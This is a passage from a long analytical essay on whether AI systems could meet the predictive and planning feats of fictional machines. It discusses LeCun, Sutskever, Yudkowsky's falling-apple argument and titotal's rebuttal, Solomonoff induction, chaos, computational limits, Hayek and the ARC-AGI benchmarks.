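LeCun has also long argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. In 2026 he was still arguing that AI lags behind people at physical tasks. When Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied on 22 November that there was still no level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI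 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports other users' objections, including the point that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

Sutskever had taken this objection further a year earlier, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025. He said that evolution may have given people an excellent starting point for vision and movement. He thought that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. The 20 hours count only the last part of learning to drive, so LeCun's comparison makes human learning look faster than it is.

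Sutskever sees better evidence in mathematics and programming. Both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them with much less practice than models need. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compares two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that look like the benchmarks they want to do well on. Together, the narrow training and the choice of tasks would explain how a model can pass very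 hard tests and yet, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

Sutskever described only part of his remedy. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single grade. A *value function* estimates along the way how well things are going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But Sutskever said that training could achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so this can't be the missing piece. He also wants systems to keep learning after release, like a gifted 15-year-old who starts a job knowing little about it. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said he had ideas about the principle that makes people generalise so well but could not discuss them, so readers can assess his diagnosis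 but not that principle.

### A catalogue of failures

If current methods lack something essential, the same kinds of mistake should keep turning up as models improve. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many tests by other researchers and classifies the failures by the kind of reasoning involved and by the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (objects, space and physical action). A *fundamental* failure comes from the way language models are built or trained and appears across many tasks. An *application-specific* limitation affects one area, and a *robustness* failure occurs when a model answers a question well but answers differently after a trivial change to the question.

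One of the fundamental failures is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who identified the problem in 2023, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Training models to predict the next token explains this fairly well. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but gives no practice at predicting his name from hers. Song and colleagues note that BERT, an older network that learns from the text on both sides of a missing word, does not have the problem. Adding reversed sentences to the training data also reduces it. Both facts suggest a fault in how language models are trained that developers could repair.

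Models also fail to combine facts they know. A model may know who wrote a novel and where that writer was born, and still answer wrongly when asked where the novel's author was born. It helps if the model writes out a chain of thought that starts with the author's name. Models struggle to count the letters in a word for a more mundane reason: they receive tokens, not letters.

Song and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and the newest models they name are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025, so their review is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. One of the failures they call fundamental, inferring a rule from a few examples, has since been at least partly overcome, because GPT-6 Astra had to do this to solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. Other failures may persist. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep a permanent collection of past failures and rerun it on each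 new model, which would show directly whether they do. Marcus, who disclosed that Goodman once worked with him at a start-up, presented the review in February as proof that spending close to a trillion dollars had not changed the problem. A survey of mostly older models can't support a claim that strong.

### The argument behind the diagnoses

Most of this case can be summarized as one argument. People can reason from a few observations because they build compact models of how things work and reuse them. Current training rewards correct predictions and answers whether or not the network builds such models, so scale alone will not produce them.

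Chollet gives the clearest example of the first premise. A network that learned to land a rocket on the Moon by trial and error would need tens of thousands or millions of launches, whereas engineers who know some physics can calculate a course and succeed within a few attempts. Sutskever's view fits the argument less well, since he has not said that compact models explain why people learn well.

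The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because training can produce something without rewarding it directly. A network learning to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 could try to memorise all 100 million sums, or it could learn how to add two digits and a carry, which involves only 200 cases. Training that rewards only right answers still favours the second solution, because it takes less room and works on sums the network has never seen. Experiments on whether real networks find such solutions have had mixed results. A small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board, but another network learned to predict planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity.

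GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for critics. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an ARC Prize post that Chollet reviewed before publication, reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It invented a shorthand for its notes. One line could record the lengths of several moving parts or the next three moves in order. When testers let it run code, it wrote a solver for one maze game, added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. It also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep that advantage. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Outsiders also don't know what OpenAI trained it on, so they can't tell whether it learned to build these models without being told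 to, or practised on something similar.

Astra's solvers also illustrate a second reply, that a system that writes and runs code already combines a network with symbols. The network proposes a program, an interpreter executes it exactly, and the network revises it if the result is wrong, much like Chollet's guided search. Alpöge and Claude's proof relied on the same combination, with 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Marcus can reasonably say that symbols turned out to be necessary, though supporters of scaling can reply that nobody had to redesign the network to get them.

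Chollet does not accept that coding agents are what he meant. According to Summify, he says they succeed because tests show whether their code works, not because they have become better at handling novelty. He proposes a learner that would store short programs instead of the billions of numbers in a network. If he is right about coding agents, they should struggle on unfamiliar problems that have no ready test.

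A third reply is that too many of the failures critics predicted have since disappeared. Chollet's textbook says language models are "entirely incapable" of combining functions into new ones, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's solvers. He attributes some of the earlier improvements to developers patching failures one by one, with more than 25,000 people working full time to correct models' mistakes. That may well explain the improvement on steel and feathers, but it is much less convincing for games that ARC Prize keeps private. Still, passing these tests does not answer LeCun or Sutskever, whose claims are about the physical world and how far learning generalizes. Understanding AI notes that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

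### The network or the whole system

Chollet's diagnosis applies mainly to current methods in the narrow sense. He describes a network that looks up an answer, and he accepted in his textbook that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI previewed in December 2024, showed signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" because it could search for a solution while it worked. He objects that such systems use far too much data and computation, so they could meet the modest standard and still disappoint him. Marcus's diagnosis also concerns the narrow sense, because a network with a code interpreter and a proof checker has the explicit rules he asked for. He still rejects the systems companies sell because they are unreliable, but better checking might fix that.

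LeCun rejects the broad sense as well. A code interpreter can calculate how far a cup will fall, but someone first has to notice that the cup is near the edge and that the cat is about to jump. Developers could attach a separate network that predicts such things, but that is the remedy LeCun proposes.

Sutskever's objection also applies to the whole system, because adding tools and parallel copies doesn't change how the network learns. Stored notes let a system use what it learned earlier, which is part of what he wants. His diagnosis could be entirely correct without ruling out the modest standard, which doesn't depend on how much practice a machine needed. A slow learner can still become the best in the world at any task its developers can let it attempt millions of times. Asimov's Machines ran the world economy, which they could not practise this way because there was only one.

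## The case that no method could do what the stories show

A better learning method would resolve Sutskever's objection, but it would not help a machine whose evidence does not contain the answer. People who hold the third position think the machines in the stories would often face this problem, no matter who built them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued nearly the opposite in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

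In the story, stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in a pattern that makes sense only from Earth. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, treats the flickers as binary digits. After about six weeks it has 4,194,304 of them, which form a picture. A second picture follows ten years later, and by then people have guessed that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. They work out laws for how the objects move, correct the laws when the third picture arrives, and find that the fifth picture almost exactly matches their prediction.

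Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", a machine that revises its probabilities perfectly by Bayes' rule, watching a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

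He adds that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but would be under direct consideration. On a generous reading, he claims only that the machine would have the theory on its list, without necessarily believing it. That is hard to refute, because Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it, and a machine that went through mathematical theories in order of simplicity would eventually reach general relativity. The important questions are how high the theory would rank and whether observing the apple would have moved it up.

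### What three frames show

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied at length in 2023, interpreting the claim more strongly to mean that the machine would think Newton's law of gravity very likely after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Much of the argument also counts against the generous reading.

titotal accepts that one can learn a good deal from the frames. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, the middle of its surface shifts more than the edges, and markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. This suggests that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that it is speeding up.

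Three video frames of a falling apple cannot show much more than one acceleration. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 1.6 millimetres. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres (3 pixels) by the second and 22 millimetres (14 pixels) by the third. Those three positions are just enough to calculate the acceleration. Testing whether it is constant would take a fourth frame.

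Many laws fit such a measurement. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's law also fits, but only if an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lies millions of times further away than anything in view. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts against such a theory.

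Newton's law also says that two apples attract each other, which most of its rivals do not. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Here titotal mistakenly gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared. Dividing the force by the apple's mass gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times as much. Each apple would therefore move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not a tenth of a nanometre, and in empty space the two would meet after about 30 hours, not five days.

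Even with the correction, the webcam couldn't detect the apples' attraction to each other. A nanometre is roughly a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls. The camera would record two apples falling side by side without getting closer, which would look like evidence against attraction to anyone who didn't know that the Earth was pulling on both.

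Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in 1798, but he needed lead weights of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions for a falling object differ by roughly one part in a billion, so over those 22 millimetres they differ by less than the width of an atom.

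Astronomers found the first evidence against Newton's theory of gravity in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts. (titotal's post gives 38, which matches Urbain Le Verrier's original estimate of 1859.) The next evidence was that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. Astronomers needed special photographic equipment and an eclipse to measure this.

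The post includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asks readers to think how a machine might deduce general relativity from them. It reveals at the end that both pictures came from computer graphics software that contained no theory of gravity, so a machine that deduced one would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Readers who commented on the post had some good answers. One said that Newton's law should not be the default, because the equations of general relativity are short for anyone familiar with curved geometry, and being slow to compute does not make them complicated. Another pointed out that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because a force that spreads out evenly gets weaker as the area of a sphere grows. Others looked for evidence besides the fall itself. Apples and grass need stable atoms and chemistry, which Newton's mechanics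 alone does not explain, and the coloured fringes that a lens produces are evidence about the nature of light, the subject from which Einstein started.

titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals at each point, for red, green and blue, and nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from those. Einstein also had Maxwell's equations and decades of measurements to work with. That seems right about light. The point about defaults is the best of the answers, because it defends exactly what Yudkowsky claimed. But if two theories predict the same pixels, the pixels can't favour either, and their order on the list depends entirely on the machine's prior.

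### How much a bit can tell

Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly. A million hypotheses take about 20 bits, and a billion take about 30.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses with a share p of that probability predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 1 turns up with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 turns up with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected amount eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

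By this measure, three frames are more than enough. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, holds 7,372,800 bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. One commenter guessed that the known laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Even if that guess is a hundred times too low, the frames contain far more bits than the laws.

Nearly all of those bits concern the colour of the apple, the shadows and the noise in the camera, which don't help to choose between competing laws of gravity. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on gives you little more information than a toy camera would. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, has a simpler example. If someone says they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence,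 however great, could work out the sex of the third from that.

Thinking for longer does not get round this. Call the world X, the frames Y, and whatever the machine concludes from the frames alone Z. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Deep Thought could spend seven and a half million years on the frames without learning anything about the world that they did not already contain. But Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that real reasoners have limited time, so a better method can still bring out information that was there all along. Yudkowsky is probably right that Einstein's evidence contained more than Einstein got out of it.

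### The best possible predictor

Yudkowsky's model of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. The probability of seeing a string of bits x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more, but none gets a weight of zero. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

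This makes the generous reading of the apple claim true but rather uninformative, because general relativity would be under consideration before the first frame arrived, along with every other computable theory. Suppose "things speed up downwards" predicts the same frames as a full theory of gravity with a planet below the picture, but the full theory takes 60 more bits to write down. The full theory then has 2^−60 of the simple rule's weight, or about a billionth of a billionth, and that ratio is the same after the third frame as before the first.

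In 1978 Solomonoff proved how good this predictor is. Let μ be the true probability of the next bit, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes μ. As *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) sets out, the expected total of all its squared errors, over an infinite future, obeys

E[Σ (M − μ)²] ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2

The proof depends on one inequality, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls its central ingredient: M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). The mixture gives the true process a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)), so its total loss, measured in bits like the loss in pretraining, exceeds the true process's by at most K(μ). A predicted probability that differs from the true one by d adds at least 2d²/ln 2 bits to the loss on average. Summing these additions gives the bound.

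If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to no more than about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the predictor can expect to make at most about 35,000 errors of that size, however long the sequence. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't specify when the errors will occur, so *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it a justification for using the method on *long* sequences of low complexity.

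Even this predictor would fall short of what the people who trusted HAL expected. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the theorem is about learning the probabilities of outcomes, not predicting every outcome. When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the perfect reasoner soon learns that the chance of heads is 50%, but it still predicts wrongly half the time, however many tosses it sees.

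The length of a program also depends on the programming language. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the language shifts the error bound only by a constant, which hardly matters over an infinite future. After only three frames, though, that constant matters a great deal. General relativity is short in a language with curved geometry built in but long in one designed for video games. The commenters therefore can't settle which theory is simpler without first choosing a language, and choosing a language means choosing a prior.

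Nobody can build this predictor, because it would have to run every program, some of which run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones. In 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, you can write a program that computes its prediction for the next bit and then outputs the opposite. The predictor is wrong every time, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about as complex itself. This means no short algorithm can learn to predict everything, so a good general reasoner needs a lot of built-in or learned knowledge.

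Researchers disagree about how closely today's systems approximate the ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues in its title that language models do approximate it. Zenil and colleagues, who favour a rival method, tested 26 language models on digits generated by small programs. A mixture of rules that gives one simple rule a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, behind that rule. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind a rule that just counts how often each digit has appeared, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. The largest model tested had 35 billion adjustable numbers, so the results may not apply to the leading systems.

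### Choosing what to look at

Yudkowsky's machine can only watch. A machine that can choose its next observation is in a much better position, because it can look for a case where its theories make different predictions. If an experiment's result has a one-in-a-million chance under the simple rule and the full theory predicts it, that result provides about 20 bits of evidence for the full theory. Three such results would close the 60-bit gap.

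With the right instrument, physicists can find such a case almost anywhere. In 2022 physicists at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, used an atomic clock to detect time running at different rates at heights about a millimetre apart, an effect predicted by general relativity but not by Newton's theory. They didn't need planets or eclipses, but they needed one of the best clocks in the world and had to know from theory what to look for. titotal agrees that an AI could repeat the history of physics "way, way faster" than people did, as long as it could do the experiments.

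A machine could also start from other people's experiments. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is impossible, because intelligent systems are fast only when they can reuse what they have already learned. A present-day language model shown a falling apple can name general relativity because its training text includes a lot of physics. This might look like the story's feat of deriving the theory from the apple, but most of the model's evidence came from a century of measurements and very little from the apple.

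Experiments are less help with a future that happens only once, such as next year's economy, which the machine has to predict.

### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to reply to him. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles in every period T, a forecast stays useful for about

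t = T · log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Making instruments a thousand times as precise therefore extends the forecast by log₂ 1,000, or about ten, doubling times. If errors doubled every day, that would add ten days of useful forecasts, and another ten would require instruments a million times as precise as the original ones. Weather simulations get better every year at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days, Heninger and Johnson say, they do worse than quoting the usual weather for that place. Quantum physics also sets a minimum for the initial error, so no instrument could extend the forecast indefinitely.

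Chaos rules out less than this may suggest. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 molecules of air. After a few collisions nobody can say where any one of them is, yet the temperature and pressure of the room are easy to predict. Climate is more predictable than weather for a similar reason. Predicting averages doesn't always work, since in some systems the averages also change chaotically.

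Steering can also succeed where forecasting fails. Suppose a system's error doubles every second and someone can measure it to within a millimetre. Without correction, the error grows to about a kilometre in 20 seconds. If they measure and correct it every second, it never gets much above two millimetres, even though their forecasts are no better. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems in a regular cycle. NASA had already used this sensitivity to small changes in the 1980s to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet on very little fuel.

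A machine that governs is therefore better placed than one that only forecasts, and the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" do steer events, by adjusting the instructions they give managers. But steering requires frequent measurements and a way to influence the system. People may also be hard to influence reliably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they say the question is still open.

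### Too many possible plans

A machine can have all the information it needs and still run out of time. A route planner with a complete map could find the shortest round trip through a list of cities by trying every route. At a billion routes a second, this would take almost two years for 20 cities and about ten million years for 25. Economic plans multiply in the same way. If each of 100 factories can produce at three levels, there are 3^100 possible plans, or about 5 × 10^47.

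*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* concludes that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last, even on computers millions of times as powerful as today's. That is true of trying every route, but good algorithms rule out most routes without checking them individually. In 2006 mathematicians finished proving which tour was the shortest through 85,900 points in a circuit-design problem. The problem is easier if a slightly longer route is acceptable. One well-known fast method guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than going direct, and other methods usually come within a few percent.

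For some problems, though, an almost correct answer is useless. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a key with one wrong bit won't decrypt the message. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

These difficulties are not all proven limits, because nobody has ruled out fast exact methods for most of the famous hard problems. If OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, the work needed to solve one central problem grows more slowly with the problem's size than mathematicians assumed. That might not help much in practice. For a problem of size n, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential, but a method that took that many steps would still need about 10^30 of them when n = 10,000.

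### Rules without shortcuts

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argues for a more general limit. Predicting a system means finding its outcome with less work than the system itself does, and he thinks many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he calls *computational irreducibility*. His 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?* concludes that this property will prevent AI from ever completely solving science.

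Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells with a rule that sets each cell's colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, some produce stripes, and others produce patterns so irregular that the only known way to find the millionth row is to calculate the 999,999 rows before it. Wolfram trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton. The network continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right.

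Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, physicists at the University of Illinois, replied that scientists rarely need to know the state of every cell. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that described the blocks. Running the old rule and then grouping has to give the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a black region loses one block from each end at every step. Anyone can therefore work out that a region of 21 blocks disappears at the eleventh step, without running either rule.

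In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules in this way. But some of the new rules are as complicated as the ones they replace, and the easily predicted version of rule 110, the only rule they knew to be provably irreducible, was trivial. They failed to simplify the other 16 rules and could not say whether this was for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

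Wolfram accepts a good part of this. He says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are what scientists study, and that AI may help find more of them. The remaining limit is that nobody can choose in advance which questions will fall into a pocket. You can use the blocks of rule 146 to predict when a large black region will vanish, but not what any particular cell will do.

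### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection in 1945, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that a central planner's problem is more about getting the facts than calculating with them, because the facts are scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances, such as that a machine is idle or that a ship will leave half empty. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

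A modern planner could collect far more information than Hayek's could. Sensors and sales records provide data continuously, and an AI system could interview every warehouse manager in a country on the same afternoon. It could also set prices and watch how people respond. But managers may have reasons to lie about their spare capacity, and some of the knowledge does not exist until someone has to make a decision. A shopkeeper may not know what she would do if her rent doubled. Hayek's point means that more computing power alone would not make central planning work, though it does not prove that planning must fail.

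### What the limits leave standing

Missing information and chaos make the strong standard impossible to meet. No method can soundly choose one answer when the evidence fits several equally well, or avoid errors in predicting particular events whose causes are too small to measure. A machine could avoid being wrong by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, since a 50% forecast for a fair coin is not a mistake. But the people in the stories want definite answers. In an evenly matched election, Multivac's forecast would be close to 50%, so the country would still need a vote to choose the winner.

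The limits on planning are weaker evidence that no method could do what the stories show. Intractability and irreducibility rule out a machine that always finds the best plan or foresees every detail, but the stories seldom need that much. The Machines' admirers would have been satisfied with an economy that wasted very little, and approximate methods are often good at that. The limits matter more for problems that need an exact answer, such as code-breaking.

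None of these arguments implies that machines can't exceed human ability. Under the modest standard, the human experts face the same missing facts, growing errors and number of possible plans as the machine. A machine with more computing power can search more of those plans, and it may find regularities that people have missed. The limits do reduce how far it can outperform the experts. It can only match them in predicting the sex of the third sibling, and the best possible forecast of a given day's weather a month ahead may be barely better than the climate average.

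Hayek's argument does expose a gap in the modest standard. A market draws on facts that no single person has, even an expert, so a machine could plan an economy better than any human planner with the same information and still do worse than the prices it replaced.

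## Can models learn new rules from a few observations?

People can often learn a rule from very little evidence. A child who watches two rounds of a card game can usually join in the third. Supporters of scaling expect models to learn this way too, and to need fewer examples as developers add training and thinking time.

Those who think current methods lack something essential expect a lasting gap. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, similarly wrote in a March 2025 announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), that the tests expose gaps that do not close by themselves as developers scale up. People who hold the third position can predict only that models and people will both fail when the observations fit several rules equally well,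 not which will learn faster when the observations fit only one.

### Trillions of words, then a handful of examples

A language model learns in two ways. Training changes the numbers in the network and uses trillions of words. During a task, the numbers stay fixed and the model learns patterns from the text it is given, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Suppose a user writes that in an invented language "blick" means cup, "blicka" means cups and "dorp" means spoon. A good model asked for the word for "spoons" will answer "dorpa", although nobody trained it on that language.

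Researchers at Anthropic worked out part of the mechanism in 2022. Some components of the network, which they named induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. If "Mrs" came before "Okafor" on the first page of a story, the model gives "Okafor" a higher probability after the next "Mrs". Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical, which may help models continue patterns that were not in their training data. Pretraining produces this ability because ordinary text repeats itself, so using earlier text to predict the next token lowers the loss.

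Training takes far more data. A child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, as in English, that is about 27 trillion words. A child hearing seven million words a year would need almost four million years to hear that many.

BabyLM, an annual competition, tests how much of that text a network needs. Entrants in its main category train a model on at most 100 million words. In the first round, in 2023, the winning entry did better overall than some models trained on trillions of words. Much of the testing was on grammar, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys to the cupboard are here" than to "the keys to the cupboard is here". Entrants could also train their models on the same text many times. In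 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, and in 2025 they allowed at most ten passes through the text.

So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. A model probably needs most of the remaining trillions of words for other things, such as facts, programming and styles of argument, most of which a twelve-year-old hasn't learned. Children do need less text, but the ratio of 270,000 between Qwen3's training text and BabyLM's limit exaggerates the gap, because Qwen3 ends up knowing much more than a child.

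Supporters of scaling also reply that evolution gives a child a prior, while a network starts from random numbers, so pretraining has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and experience. The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain, while Qwen3's training text would fill about 140 terabytes. But the genome contains only what evolution kept from hundreds of millions of years of lives, and a trained network is also much smaller than the text it learned from. A small prior can still save a learner a lot of data if it is the right one. The prior from evolution can't contain English vocabulary, though, or (as Sutskever argues) much help with programming.

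LeCun prefers to count what a child sees. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for a total of 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That makes about 10^14 bytes, close to the size of Qwen3's training text. The comparison is fair for learning how objects behave but less convincing for language, because blind children learn to talk too, and most of what anyone sees has no bearing on grammar.

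The critics are right that networks need far more training data than people do, but that doesn't settle whether a trained network can learn a new rule quickly.

### One puzzle, three examples

Chollet built his tests around this question. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

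Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. If two students master a game with a difficulty of 100 units, both start with priors worth 10, and one needs 10 units of practice while the other needs 90, their scores are the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and practice. The first scores 100/20 = 5 and the second 100/100 = 1. A chess program with good moves built in would get little credit, because its programmers supplied the skill. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula can guide test design but can't be used to calculate actual scores.

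The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, are designed to keep priors equal by using only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. A puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

A puzzle might show blue shapes on a black background. In the first pair, the shapes have two, three and five cells, and the five-cell shape turns red. In the second, they have one and four cells, and the four-cell shape turns red. The rule might be "colour the biggest shape" or "colour any shape with at least four cells". In the third pair, the shapes have two, five and six cells, and only the six-cell shape turns red, which rules out the second idea. If the new grid has shapes of two and three cells, the solver should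 colour the one with three.

The examples don't strictly prove this. The rule "Colour the biggest shape unless it has exactly three cells" also fits all of them but gives a different answer. People reject that rule because it is needlessly complicated, so a solver needs a prior like theirs as well as the examples. To make sure that people agree on the answer, ARC Prize kept a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two members of the public had solved it.

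Models have since achieved high scores on both versions. GPT-4o, a language model without special training in reasoning, scored about 5% on the first version in 2024. In December of that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles.

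*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format of the first version but used harder puzzles. When it was released in March 2025, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning models scored only in the single digits. Sixteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

Chollet was right that more pretraining alone did little for these puzzles. The gains came when developers added reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Supporters of scaling count both as part of scaling, and by that definition Kamradt's gap did close as scaling continued.

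### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with games in which the player has to find the evidence instead of getting it all at once. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win.

Suppose one key moves a small square to the right but does nothing when the square is next to a grey line. The player might guess that grey lines are walls. The square then crosses a yellow patch, and a symbol in the corner of the screen rotates. A shape beside the exit looks like the same symbol turned upside down, so perhaps the two have to match. The player tries matching them, and the next level begins with an extra obstacle. ARC Prize divides this work into exploring, building a model of the game, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it.

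People with no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best model at the launch scored 0.37%. The two figures are not on the same scale, because the human one counts games that somebody finished, while a model's score on a level is

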